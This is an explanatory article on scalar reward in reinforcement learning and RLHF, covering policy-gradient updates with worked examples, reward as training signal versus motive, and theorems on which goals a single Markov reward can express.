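# Scalar reward from human feedback as a training signal and a motive in reinforcement learning

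## How a reward signal trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, something outside it scores the result with a single number, called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In chess, the reward can come from the rules of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. No such rule exists for a task like answering a medical question helpfully, so developers base the reward on human judgements, often by training a second network to predict which answers people prefer. This practice is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and companies use it to turn raw language models into assistants.

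A reward measures how good an action was but doesn't show whether another action would have scored higher, so the agent has to try different actions. In supervised learning, by contrast, each example comes with its correct answer. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this difference between evaluating and instructing as the most important feature of the subject.

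### Pleasure, pain and hedonistic neurons

The idea of training a machine by reward is about as old as artificial intelligence. In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no settled action for a configuration, it chose one at random and recorded the choice provisionally. A pain signal then cancelled all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. The scheme resembles the Law of Effect, stated by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1911, under which animals tend to repeat a response closely followed by satisfaction and drop one followed by discomfort. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, gives the modern interpretation of pain and pleasure in a machine as a numerical signal.

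Trial-and-error learning later went out of fashion. According to Sutton and Barto, many researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who thought they were studying reinforcement learning were actually studying supervised learning. They give most of the credit for the revival to Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who thought the field had lost the "hedonic" side of behaviour, the drive to bring about some results and avoid others. Klopf even proposed that single neurons are hedonists, each seeking a local kind of pleasure. The Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to test his ideas. Andrew Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton joined about a year later as a graduate student. Barto told Communications of the ACM that Klopf's proposal was "kind of a crazy idea", since people then treated neurons as logic gates. The funders required little beyond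 a report, and Barto and Sutton used that freedom to develop much of modern reinforcement learning. The magazine's *A Rewarding Line of Work* reports that they received the 2024 Turing Award for it.

So the subject took its words from theories about what animals, and even neurons, are after. The mathematics makes no use of pleasure.

### States, actions and returns

The *agent* is the learner and decision-maker, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later the environment enters a new state and produces a *reward*, which is always a single number. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It can be a lookup table, but in current systems it is usually a neural network. For a language model, the state is the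 text so far, and the action is the next word or word-piece, or the whole answer if that is treated as one action.

Designers usually care about more than the next reward. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later ones normally counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. With γ at 0.5, rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 give a return at the start of −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2, compared with a plain sum of 12. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

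The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return from starting there and following that policy. It can differ considerably from the immediate reward, as in an example from Sutton and Barto. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special square gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent on the bottom row, where a random mover often hits the edge. If the agent moves at random and γ is 0.9, that square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10. Another special square gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it leads to a square with a positive value. With the same rewards but the best possible policy, the first square's value rises to 24.4, since the agent keeps returning to it.

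The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state.

### One update, step by step

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and RLHF commonly relies on them. The gradient in the name is the direction in which a small change to a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) raises some quantity fastest. A single update runs like this:

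1. The network takes in the state and produces a score for each action. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: e raised to the action's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions.
2. The program draws one action at random according to those probabilities and carries it out.
3. A scoring process outside the network computes the reward or, in a task with several steps, the rewards that make up the return.
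4. The learning rule subtracts a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the average score.
5. The learning rule works out which small change to the weights would make the action just taken more probable.
6. It makes that change, multiplied by the learning rate and by the difference from step 4. If the difference is negative the change runs backwards, and the action becomes less probable.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, α for the learning rate, b for the baseline and π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s:

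θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

The smallest case has one situation and two actions, "left" and "right". The agent can store one score for each action, which Sutton and Barto call a preference, instead of using a network. The preferences start equal, so each action has probability 0.5. Left earns a reward of 1, right earns 0, and the learning rate is 0.4. Under the rule above, the preference for the action taken changes by α(R − b)(1 − π), where π is that action's probability. The preference for the other action changes by −α(R − b)π, where π is the other action's probability.

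Suppose the program draws left and the baseline is zero. Left's preference rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and right's falls by 0.2. The gap between them is now 0.4, so softmax raises left's probability from 0.50 to 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60. If the program had drawn right, the reward of zero would have made the change zero, and the policy would have stayed the same.

If the baseline is instead 0.5, the average reward of a policy that picks each action half the time, left's reward is 0.5 above it. Drawing left then moves each preference by 0.1, half as much as before, so the gap is 0.2 and left's probability rises to about 0.55. Drawing right now also changes the preferences. Its reward is 0.5 below the baseline, which lowers right's preference by 0.1, raises left's by 0.1, and again puts left's probability at about 0.55. The two differences from the baseline, +0.5 and −0.5, are the advantages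 of the two actions.

If the baseline tracks the average reward, training also slows down as the policy becomes more certain to choose left. The average reward approaches 1, so the difference in step 4 shrinks towards zero and a reward of 1 hardly changes the policy any more. Even a large reward can have little effect on training if the baseline already accounts for it.

### Adding a constant to every reward

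If the baseline returns to zero and both rewards increase by 10, left gives a reward of 11 and right gives 10. Drawing left now puts its preference 4.4 above right's and raises left's probability to 0.99. Drawing right, still the worse action, puts right's preference 4.0 above left's and lowers left's probability to 0.02. Single updates are much larger, but their average is still 0.2, which is half of 4.4 minus half of 4.0. In the table below, the gap is left's preference minus right's after one update, with left's new probability in brackets.

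| Reward for left / right | Baseline | Gap if the draw is left | Gap if the draw is right | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | +0.4 (0.60) | 0 (0.50) | +0.2 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.5 | +0.2 (0.55) | +0.2 (0.55) | +0.2 |
| 11 / 10 | 0 | +4.4 (0.99) | −4.0 (0.02) | +0.2 |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | 0 (0.50) | +0.4 (0.60) | +0.2 |

Adding a constant c to every reward has no average effect on an action's preference, whatever the action's probability π. The constant raises the preference when the program draws that action and lowers it when the program draws another. The increase is proportional to c(1 − π) and happens a fraction π of the time, while the decrease is proportional to cπ and happens a fraction 1 − π of the time. Size times frequency is the same for both, so they cancel.

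Sutton and Barto prove the same for any number of actions, and their proof allows the baseline to be any number that does not depend on the action chosen. The baseline leaves the expected update alone but alters its variance, which affects how fast learning goes. They ran a test with ten actions whose true average rewards lay around +4, and without a baseline the learner did markedly worse. (Strictly, the average that stays fixed is that of the preferences. Softmax is curved, so the average *probability* of left after one step is about 0.55 in the first row and 0.50 in the third, and the violent updates waste most of the lesson.)

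In the bottom row of the table, which bears on Turing's pleasure and pain, left earns nothing, right loses a point, and the learner never receives a positive reward. The average update is still the same as when left earned a prize. Under this learning rule, prizes and penalties are positions on one scale with no natural zero, and only left's one-point advantage over right matters. Even the size of that advantage means little by itself, because doubling every reward and the baseline has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

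In tasks with many steps, the effect of adding a constant c to every reward depends on how the episode ends, and Sutton and Barto set two exercises on this. If a task never ends, the constant raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the agent's own actions can end the episode, the constant can change which policy is best. For example, a maze with a reward of −1 per step favours a quick exit. Adding 2 to each reward gives the agent +1 for every step it stays inside, so the best policy is never to leave. When the reward comes only once, at the end of an episode that is sure to finish, the constant adds the same amount to every undiscounted return and does not affect which policy is best.

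### Which learners contain a prediction of reward

Policy-gradient learning is only one way to use a reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sorts the main methods into value-based, policy-based and model-based. These methods differ in what they store inside the agent, and that difference is the relevant one for asking what the agent might be pursuing.

A value-based learner stores predictions. In the left-right example, it would keep an estimate of the reward for each action, nudge that estimate towards the actual reward after each trial, and mostly pick the action with the higher estimate. After many trials, the estimates would be roughly 1 for left and 0 for right. Adding 10 to both rewards would change this learner's estimates to roughly 11 and 10, and an engineer could read these predicted rewards from its memory. When actions have consequences over several steps,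 the estimate has to cover the whole return. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, moves the estimate for an action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

Model-based methods use a description of the environment that includes which states follow from each action and, usually, what reward comes with them. The program plans by computing the consequences of possible actions before it takes one. If someone swaps the payoffs in the model so that the right-hand option earns 1, the program picks that option on its next choice, without any new trials.

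A policy-gradient learner chooses actions according to preferences, and in Sutton and Barto's words, a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward". If the learner has two actions, left and right, adding 1,000 to both preferences leaves the probabilities unchanged. After long training, the preferences might be +3 for left and −3 for right, but an engineer could not tell from those numbers whether the payoffs had been 1 and 0, 11 and 10, or 0 and −1. If the payoffs are then swapped, the learner keeps choosing left until enough new updates have reversed the gap. A large network trained by policy gradient could come to encode predictions of reward if they helped it select actions, but the update rule does not require it to.

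Many practical systems combine the approaches. In actor–critic methods, which Barto, Sutton and Anderson applied in 1983 to balancing a pole on a moving cart, the *actor* is the policy and the *critic* is a learner of values. After each step the critic side computes an error from its own predictions, where V is its estimate of a state's value:

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(this state)

A positive δ means the step went better than predicted, and the same δ adjusts both actor and critic. Dopamine neurons in monkeys show a similar pattern. At first they respond to an unexpected drop of juice. After training they respond to the earliest cue that predicts it, and their activity falls below its normal level when the juice fails to come. The match is imperfect, because the simplest version of the theory predicts a dip in activity at the usual time if the juice comes early, and experimenters found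 none.

In Sutton and Barto's diagram of an actor–critic network, the actor has no direct access to the reward. Instead, it receives the temporal-difference error δ, which is used to adjust its connection weights. The system as a whole therefore predicts reward, but the part that selects actions need not, and engineers can discard the critic after training. The actor and critic are less separate when they share layers of one network, because some of the weights that produce the actions also help predict reward.

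### Training signal and motive

In ordinary policy-gradient training, the reward goes to the learning rule rather than to the policy network. The network receives a state and produces action probabilities. The learning rule then uses the reward as a multiplier on a change to the weights. The next time the network runs, its weights are slightly different, but the reward itself is no longer present. Sutton and Barto describe rewards as numbers the agent "seeks to maximize", and their basic diagram shows reward and state as adjacent arrows from the environment to the agent. A newcomer could conclude that the network receives the reward as an input, as it does the state, but the "agent" in the diagram includes the learning rule as well as the policy. Once training stops, the policy can keep working for years without anything computing a reward.

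Diagrams of reinforcement learning differ on whether reward belongs inside or outside the agent. Sutton and Barto always put the computation of reward outside because, they argue, it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. In Murphy's opening figure, the agent computes reward internally by comparing its state with a goal it holds.

The statement that reward drives an agent can mean two things. It can mean that reward was a *training signal*, so past rewards altered the weights that produce the agent's present behaviour. It can also mean that reward is a *motive*, so the trained system represents reward, or whatever hands it out, and selects actions because it expects them to bring reward. One way to test the difference is to lead a trained system to believe that the scoring has changed, without updating its weights. Its behaviour should shift to fit the new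 scoring if reward is its motive, and stay as training left it if reward only shaped it.

Reward can train a system that has no motive. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes, one for each position in the game, with a different colour of bead for each possible move. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes that had been used or removed some, depending on the result. These changes trained MENACE by reward, although nothing in the matchboxes could represent a reward. Conversely, a planning program given a complete table of rewards and consequences selects every action by its expected reward, even though it has never been trained by reward.

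Neither of these extremes describes a large trained network very well. Designers can include reward in a network's input, as in the reward-conditioned sequence models that Murphy's survey covers. Even if a language model never receives its reward as input, its training data may include a great deal of text about how companies score language models. Researchers disagree about whether training leads such systems to pursue reward, and the update rule is compatible with either answer.

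## What a single number can express

To train an agent by reward, a designer has to turn a goal into a number. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number that an agent receives over time. On this view, a delivery robot that should be both fast and gentle with parcels needs only one reward, provided someone can find the right one.

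In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that intelligence and the abilities that come with it, such as perception and language, all serve to maximise reward. In one of their examples, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles and how to persuade people to help, and it might even build a pebble-collecting company.

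The first claim is about whether a number can state a goal, and the second is about what an agent would learn by pursuing that number. Sutton's definition of intelligence connects them. In an October 2021 conversation on the site AIhub, he called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", a definition he takes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. If every goal amounts to a reward, a good enough reward maximiser is intelligent by definition. Someone could still agree that pebble collecting is easy to write as a reward but doubt that pursuing this reward would ever teach a machine to talk. Most of the mathematical work concerns the first claim, which is more precise.

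### Goals as rankings of histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which goals the reward hypothesis covers. They define a goal as a ranking of *histories*, the full sequences of an agent's observations and actions, or of lotteries over histories, since most environments involve chance. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the lottery over histories it produces ranks at least as high.

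Bowling and colleagues also give "maximising reward" a definite meaning. Each step consists of one observation and one action, and has a reward r and a discount γ between 0 and 1. The discount can differ from step to step, whereas most textbook problems fix it. The reward is called a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward and discount exist exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

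*Completeness* requires a judgment about every pair of lotteries, either that one is better or that they are equally good. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this requirement. But suppose someone can't choose between a job near their parents and a job abroad, and adding £100 to either salary doesn't help them decide. If they considered the jobs equally good, the extra £100 would have made them prefer the one that offered it. They therefore have no ranking of the two jobs, which violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers think nobody can compare.

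*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. A person who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as juice, must like coffee at least as much as juice.

*Independence* means that adding the same alternative to two options doesn't change which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers the train to the bus should also prefer "train if it's dry, taxi if it rains" to "bus if it's dry, taxi if it rains", since the two plans differ only on dry days.

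*Continuity* requires a break-even point. If a passenger prefers a window seat to an aisle seat and an aisle seat to a middle seat, then some gamble between window and middle is exactly as good as a guaranteed aisle seat. A person who would refuse any risk of death, no matter how small, for a dollar breaks this axiom.

*Temporal γ-indifference* is the new one, and it concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. Take a dentist's appointment as the step, and a beach trip and a museum trip as the futures. When γ is 1, the following two coin flips must be equally good:

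- heads is the dentist and then the beach, and tails is the museum
- heads is the dentist and then the museum, and tails is the beach

Both options give a half chance of each trip and a half chance of the dentist, and they differ only in which trip comes after the dentist. When γ is below 1, the axiom uses a weighted coin. With γ at 0.9, the branch that starts with the dentist has probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53. In general, an earlier step may change the difference in value between two futures only by multiplying it by γ.

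### From the axioms to a reward

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the first four axioms hold exactly when each history can be given a number u, its *utility*, such that lotteries rank in order of average utility. The designer can then reward the agent at each step with the change in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so computing it may require a complete memory of the history.

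The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Write t·A for step t followed by future A. In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Moving terms across gives

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

The left side involves only the future A and the right side only B, and the equation holds whichever two futures we pick. So the quantity u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every future and depends on the step t alone. That quantity is the reward r(t). Setting the utility of the empty history to zero, we get

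u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

and applying this again and again turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards:

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

This proves that the axioms are sufficient, and they are also necessary. Any ranking by average utility satisfies the first four because averages are ordinary numbers. If utility has the form r(t) + γ(t)u(A), then r(t) cancels when we compare two futures that follow the same step, leaving γ(t) times the original difference in their utilities, as the fifth axiom requires.

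The discount, γ, has to vary to cover all the usual kinds of task. A γ of 1 throughout gives an undiscounted sum of rewards, a constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 at some step ends an episode. The ranking determines which of these applies.

A preference that reverses once it is satisfied breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose dinner has a utility of 5 and a film has a utility of 3, so dinner is 2 better. After one dinner, a second dinner adds only 1 while the film still adds 3, so dinner is now 2 worse. Going from 2 better to 2 worse would require a discount of −1, which the axiom doesn't allow. The usual fix is to include hunger in the description of the situation, so that "dinner while hungry" and "dinner while full" are different steps with different rewards.

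Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues don't count these violations as counterexamples because the theorem is about goals, not how well anyone pursues them.

### Acting differently in two states

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found small tasks that no Markov reward can express. Two of their co-authors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, also wrote "Reward is enough" with Silver and Sutton.

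One of these tasks is to act differently in two states. For example, an agent walks back and forth between two rooms and sets the light to on or off each time it enters. The designer wants it to have the light on in exactly one of the rooms and doesn't mind which. The reward for entering the left room and choosing "on" is a, and for choosing "off" it is b. In the right room the rewards are c for "on" and d for "off". (Discounting multiplies each room's rewards by a constant, which we can absorb into the letters.)

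| Left room | Right room | Follows the instruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | yes | a + d |
| off | on | yes | b + c |
| on | on | no | a + c |
| off | off | no | b + d |

The two policies that follow the instruction have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, and so do the two that don't. If both good policies reach the maximum, say 10 each, the bad ones must also total 20. Neither can exceed 10, so both get 10. Making both good policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal. The reward can't even put both good policies above both bad ones, because the two pairs always have the same total.

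In terms of the axioms, the left-room choice reverses the ranking of the right-room choices, just as the first dinner reversed the ranking of dinner and the film. If the agent remembers its choice in the last room, and the reward can depend on that memory, the task becomes easy to specify with a reward of 1 whenever the new choice differs from the old one. A post on Google DeepMind's website by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) has a similar example, in which a robot should go all the way around a grid either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position alone.

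In one of the less interesting impossible tasks, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate these policies, but their histories are identical, and Bowling and colleagues assume that such policies are equally good under any goal.

Whether a reward can express a preference also depends on whether the acceptable policies must all be optimal or only better than the unacceptable ones. Suppose three of the four light policies are acceptable and only "off in both rooms" is not. No reward can make all three optimal without making the fourth optimal too. But giving a lower reward for "off" than for "on" in each room puts all three above the fourth, which may be all the designer needs.

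To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for tiny environments with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets at each setting with an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may have no correct reward to give it.

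Designing a reward is much easier when the designer needs only one good policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. In the light example, the designer could pick "left on, right off" and reward those two actions. Since such a reward always exists, Skalse and Abate call this version of the question "rather trivial". Because training on a complicated task rarely finds the optimal policy, they also require the reward to rank the imperfect policies that training will produce, which a Markov reward cannot always do.

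### Limits, risk and keeping options open

A limit on an average breaks the independence axiom. Suppose a courier firm wants as many deliveries as possible, with average overtime of at most one hour a day. A fast plan makes 12 deliveries a day with two hours of overtime, and a steady plan makes 8 with one hour. Only the steady plan is allowed, so it ranks higher. Now suppose half the days in each plan become rest days, with no deliveries or overtime. The fast plan then averages 6 deliveries and one hour of overtime a day, and the steady plan averages 4 deliveries and half an hour. Both are now allowed, and the fast plan ranks higher. Adding the same rest days to both plans has reversed their ranking, which cannot happen when plans are ranked by average reward. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can also break continuity.

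Risk aversion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. If the designer scores each policy by its average total minus more than twice the variance, the second policy scores higher. But that policy has to remember the first result, and with a Markov reward there is always an optimal policy that doesn't need to. The task violates the fifth axiom, and including the first result in the state removes the violation.

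Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility curve that flattens out, so a second million dollars adds less utility than the first. Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer could do the same to an existing reward by replacing it with one whose return is a flattened version of the old return. They proved that this is impossible when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, as it is in nearly all practical work. For such γ, if two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions the same way, their returns can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. This rules out all the standard risk-averse curves, such as the logarithm.

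This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, because the two claims describe the situation differently. If the state includes the running total, a designer can give the logarithm of that total as a single reward at the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate keep the original state and require one reward to work for every sequence, including sequences that a particular environment would never produce. They acknowledge that a single reward can be enough in particular environments, such as those where the possible paths branch like a tree and never rejoin. The designer would then need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might fail in a different one.

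Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks, which they call *modal*, concerns what an agent *could* do. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" requires the agent only to keep a way back open, not to go back. In any one environment, a designer could list the states with no way back and penalize them, but the list would be different in a building where a door locks from the other side. Skalse and Abate prove that each modal task has a suitable reward in every particular environment, but that no single reward works in all of them, except in cases where the "could" makes no real difference. This matters in practice because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to state a task without first mapping the environment. Researchers have written special algorithms for some modal tasks, and for many multi-objective and risk-averse ones, so the limit applies to ordinary rewards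 rather than to learning by trial and error in general.

### A compromise that no weighting selects

The most common way to combine several objectives is to multiply each one's score by a weight and add the results. Suppose a city is choosing a site for a clinic to serve a northern and a southern district. A northern site is worth 10 to the north and nothing to the south, or (10, 0). A southern site is worth (0, 10), and a site in between is worth (4, 4).

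Let the north have weight w and the south 1 − w. The northern, southern and middle sites then score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either the northern or the southern site always scores at least 5, because w and 1 − w can't both be below one half. So the middle site never has the highest score with any nonnegative weights. At equal weights the scores are 5, 5 and 4. A little more weight on the north selects the northern site, and a little less selects the southern one.

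Many people would still choose the middle site, since both districts benefit. A single number can express that choice, but not as a weighted sum. The designer can score each site by the benefit to the worse-off district, which gives 0, 0 and 4.

A coin flip between the northern and southern sites gives each district 5 on average, which is more than either gets from the middle site. But whichever way the coin lands, one district gets nothing. If we score each outcome and then average the scores, the coin flip is worth 0 and the middle site 4. Researchers call this method *expected scalarised return*. If we average the outcomes first and then score the result, which they call *scalarised expected return*, the coin flip is worth 5 and wins.

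Scoring after averaging violates the independence axiom. It gives the northern and southern sites a score of 0 each, but scores a coin flip between them higher. A planner has this kind of preference if they think a fair lottery is better than giving the clinic to one district outright, and no reward maximised on average can represent it.

Objectives of this second kind rank policies by their average return on each of several rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking, so can a weighted sum of the original rewards. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest of several averages, unless the same reward always has the lowest average. It also cannot express strict priorities, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", unless the rewards are so closely related that the priority makes no real difference.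 The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### One number or a list of numbers

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied directly to Silver and colleagues. They want agents to receive a *vector reward*, a list with a separate number for each objective. A self-driving car, for example, would get separate numbers for travel time, energy use and expected harm. Weighted sums can miss good compromises, as in the clinic example, but that is only part of their argument.

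They also argue that separate numbers make it easier to change an agent's priorities. An agent trained on one combined number has to learn again when its designers change the weights, while an agent that has learned the consequences for each objective can apply the new weights immediately. The second agent could also report that a detour added a few seconds and halved the chance of a collision, where the first could report only that the detour scored higher. They also think a vector reward is safer. They compare the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes everything it can reach to make paperclips, and suggest that explicit objectives for safety and ethics would make such behaviour less likely.

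Silver and colleagues consider multi-objective learning a special case of learning from a single reward, and expect a method that maximises any single reward to handle it. Vamplew and colleagues think a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after they gave a talk on the subject in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

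One reply in Sutton's favour is that a richer state, or a reward that depends on history, removes many of the counterexamples. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this can work but object that it makes learning harder. Suppose the agent must maximise speed and finish with its safety total above a threshold. That total could pass the threshold and later fall below it, so nobody can calculate the correct reward until the episode ends. The agent gets zero at every step before that, which slows learning. It also needs the running totals in its state, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with those totals might as well learn from the separate numbers for speed and safety.

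Another reply is that an agent eventually has to choose, which means ranking its options somehow. Vamplew and colleagues concede much of this. In the systems they propose, the agent applies a utility function to its list of numbers to get a single score. The main difference is that the agent combines the numbers itself after learning about each objective, instead of the designer combining them beforehand. The case for vectors is therefore mostly practical, since they keep information that a later decision may need. However, learning with several objectives generally takes more computation, and the algorithms are less mature.

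But having to choose doesn't prove the reward hypothesis. The person with two job offers will take one, but that doesn't mean they thought it better, and they might choose the other next time. The courier firm also makes a definite choice, yet its preferences violate independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

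The hypothesis still has defenders. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from the measured consequences of their own actions, and less from human judgements made in advance. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine such measurements, with feedback from the user correcting it over time. The agent would draw on many signals, and the designers could change how each one counts, but it would still maximise one number. This answers part of the complaint about flexibility but doesn't affect the theorems, which apply to any number that an agent maximises on average.

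### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

In practice, one party usually has the goal and another receives the reward. Abel and colleagues call them Alice, the designer, and Bob, the learning agent. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive. For example, she may see that a vase has broken in another room while Bob's camera shows only the carpet. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the axioms to what the designer observes. The reward may then be Markov from Alice's point of view but depend on things Bob can't see.

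A reward defines the task, and it can also provide what Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn. A robot rewarded only for reaching the exit of a large maze may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Small rewards along the way would help, but they could also change the task, for instance by making it worthwhile for the robot to circle around collecting them.

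A designer can add intermediate rewards without changing the ranking of policies by deriving them from a potential. The designer gives every state a potential Φ, such as one that is higher nearer the exit of a maze, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(this state) to each reward. The agent loses whatever it gained by approaching the exit if it moves away again. Over a long path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy.

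Other helpful rewards are not neutral in this way, but an agent may still do better with them. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched through many possible rewards, trained simulated agents on each, and scored the agents on a separate measure called fitness. In one grid world, fitness counted only the time an agent spent not being hungry, but the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best rewards took thirst into account as well, even though fitness didn't measure it. This helped agents that were still learning, whereas an agent with a perfect plan would have gone to the water without it.

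The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward that leads a particular agent to do best on the designer's own measure. The solution depends on the agent's abilities and on how long it has to learn, so a designer can have a perfectly clear goal and still be right to train the agent on a different reward. An agent that did want its reward might therefore want something its designer never valued for its own sake.

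### Whether brains use one number

Genes spread according to reproductive success, but animals mostly pursue food, water, warmth and company. Vamplew and colleagues use this to argue that natural intelligence has no single reward, but Silver and colleagues think a squirrel's many abilities could all serve one reward, such as getting food.

The monkey experiments with juice suggest that dopamine, which is involved in learning about food, drink and much else, is closer to the prediction error δ of actor–critic learning than to a single number for reward itself. Vamplew and colleagues add that a shared error signal doesn't imply a single objective, because the same kind of signal can support learning in many areas of life.

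Newer findings suggest that dopamine isn't a uniform signal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which individual dopamine neurons carried different prediction errors, tied to particular features of the situation. It also cites 2025 work by Weber and colleagues on several independent pathways that signal rewards from inside the body and act before dopamine does. If these results hold up, the brain doesn't send one identical error to all of its learning systems, though it could still combine the signals somewhere else.

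One candidate for that place is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Its activity reflects the value of different options, and some researchers think it puts them into a "common currency". Vamplew and colleagues reply that the conversion keeps changing, since the region responds more strongly to food when an animal is hungry and to drink when it is thirsty. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, similarly describe a rat whose ranking of routes through a maze changes with its hunger and thirst. This is weak evidence against a single reward, because if hunger and thirst are part of the state, one fixed formula can give food a high reward when the rat is hungry and a low one when it is full. Hamidi and Deacon accept this point and agree that having several drives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis.

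Their own objection is that bodily drives act as limits. An animal has to keep its temperature and blood salt within a range, not get as warm as possible. They compare this to gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget", a goal that, like the courier firm's overtime rule, can break independence and continuity. The comparison works only if the animal limits its *average* risk. But animals die when their actual temperature goes too far, and a single number can express such a limit. If death ends the episode, the animal loses all the food it would have eaten later, so even a reward for food alone would favour staying warm.

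## When people give the reward by hand

A designer who can't write a formula for a goal can ask a person to watch the agent and press a button when it does well or badly. The person needs no programming skills and only has to recognise progress. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people have used very simple positive and negative signals to teach animals to guide the blind, find mines and solve multi-stage puzzles.

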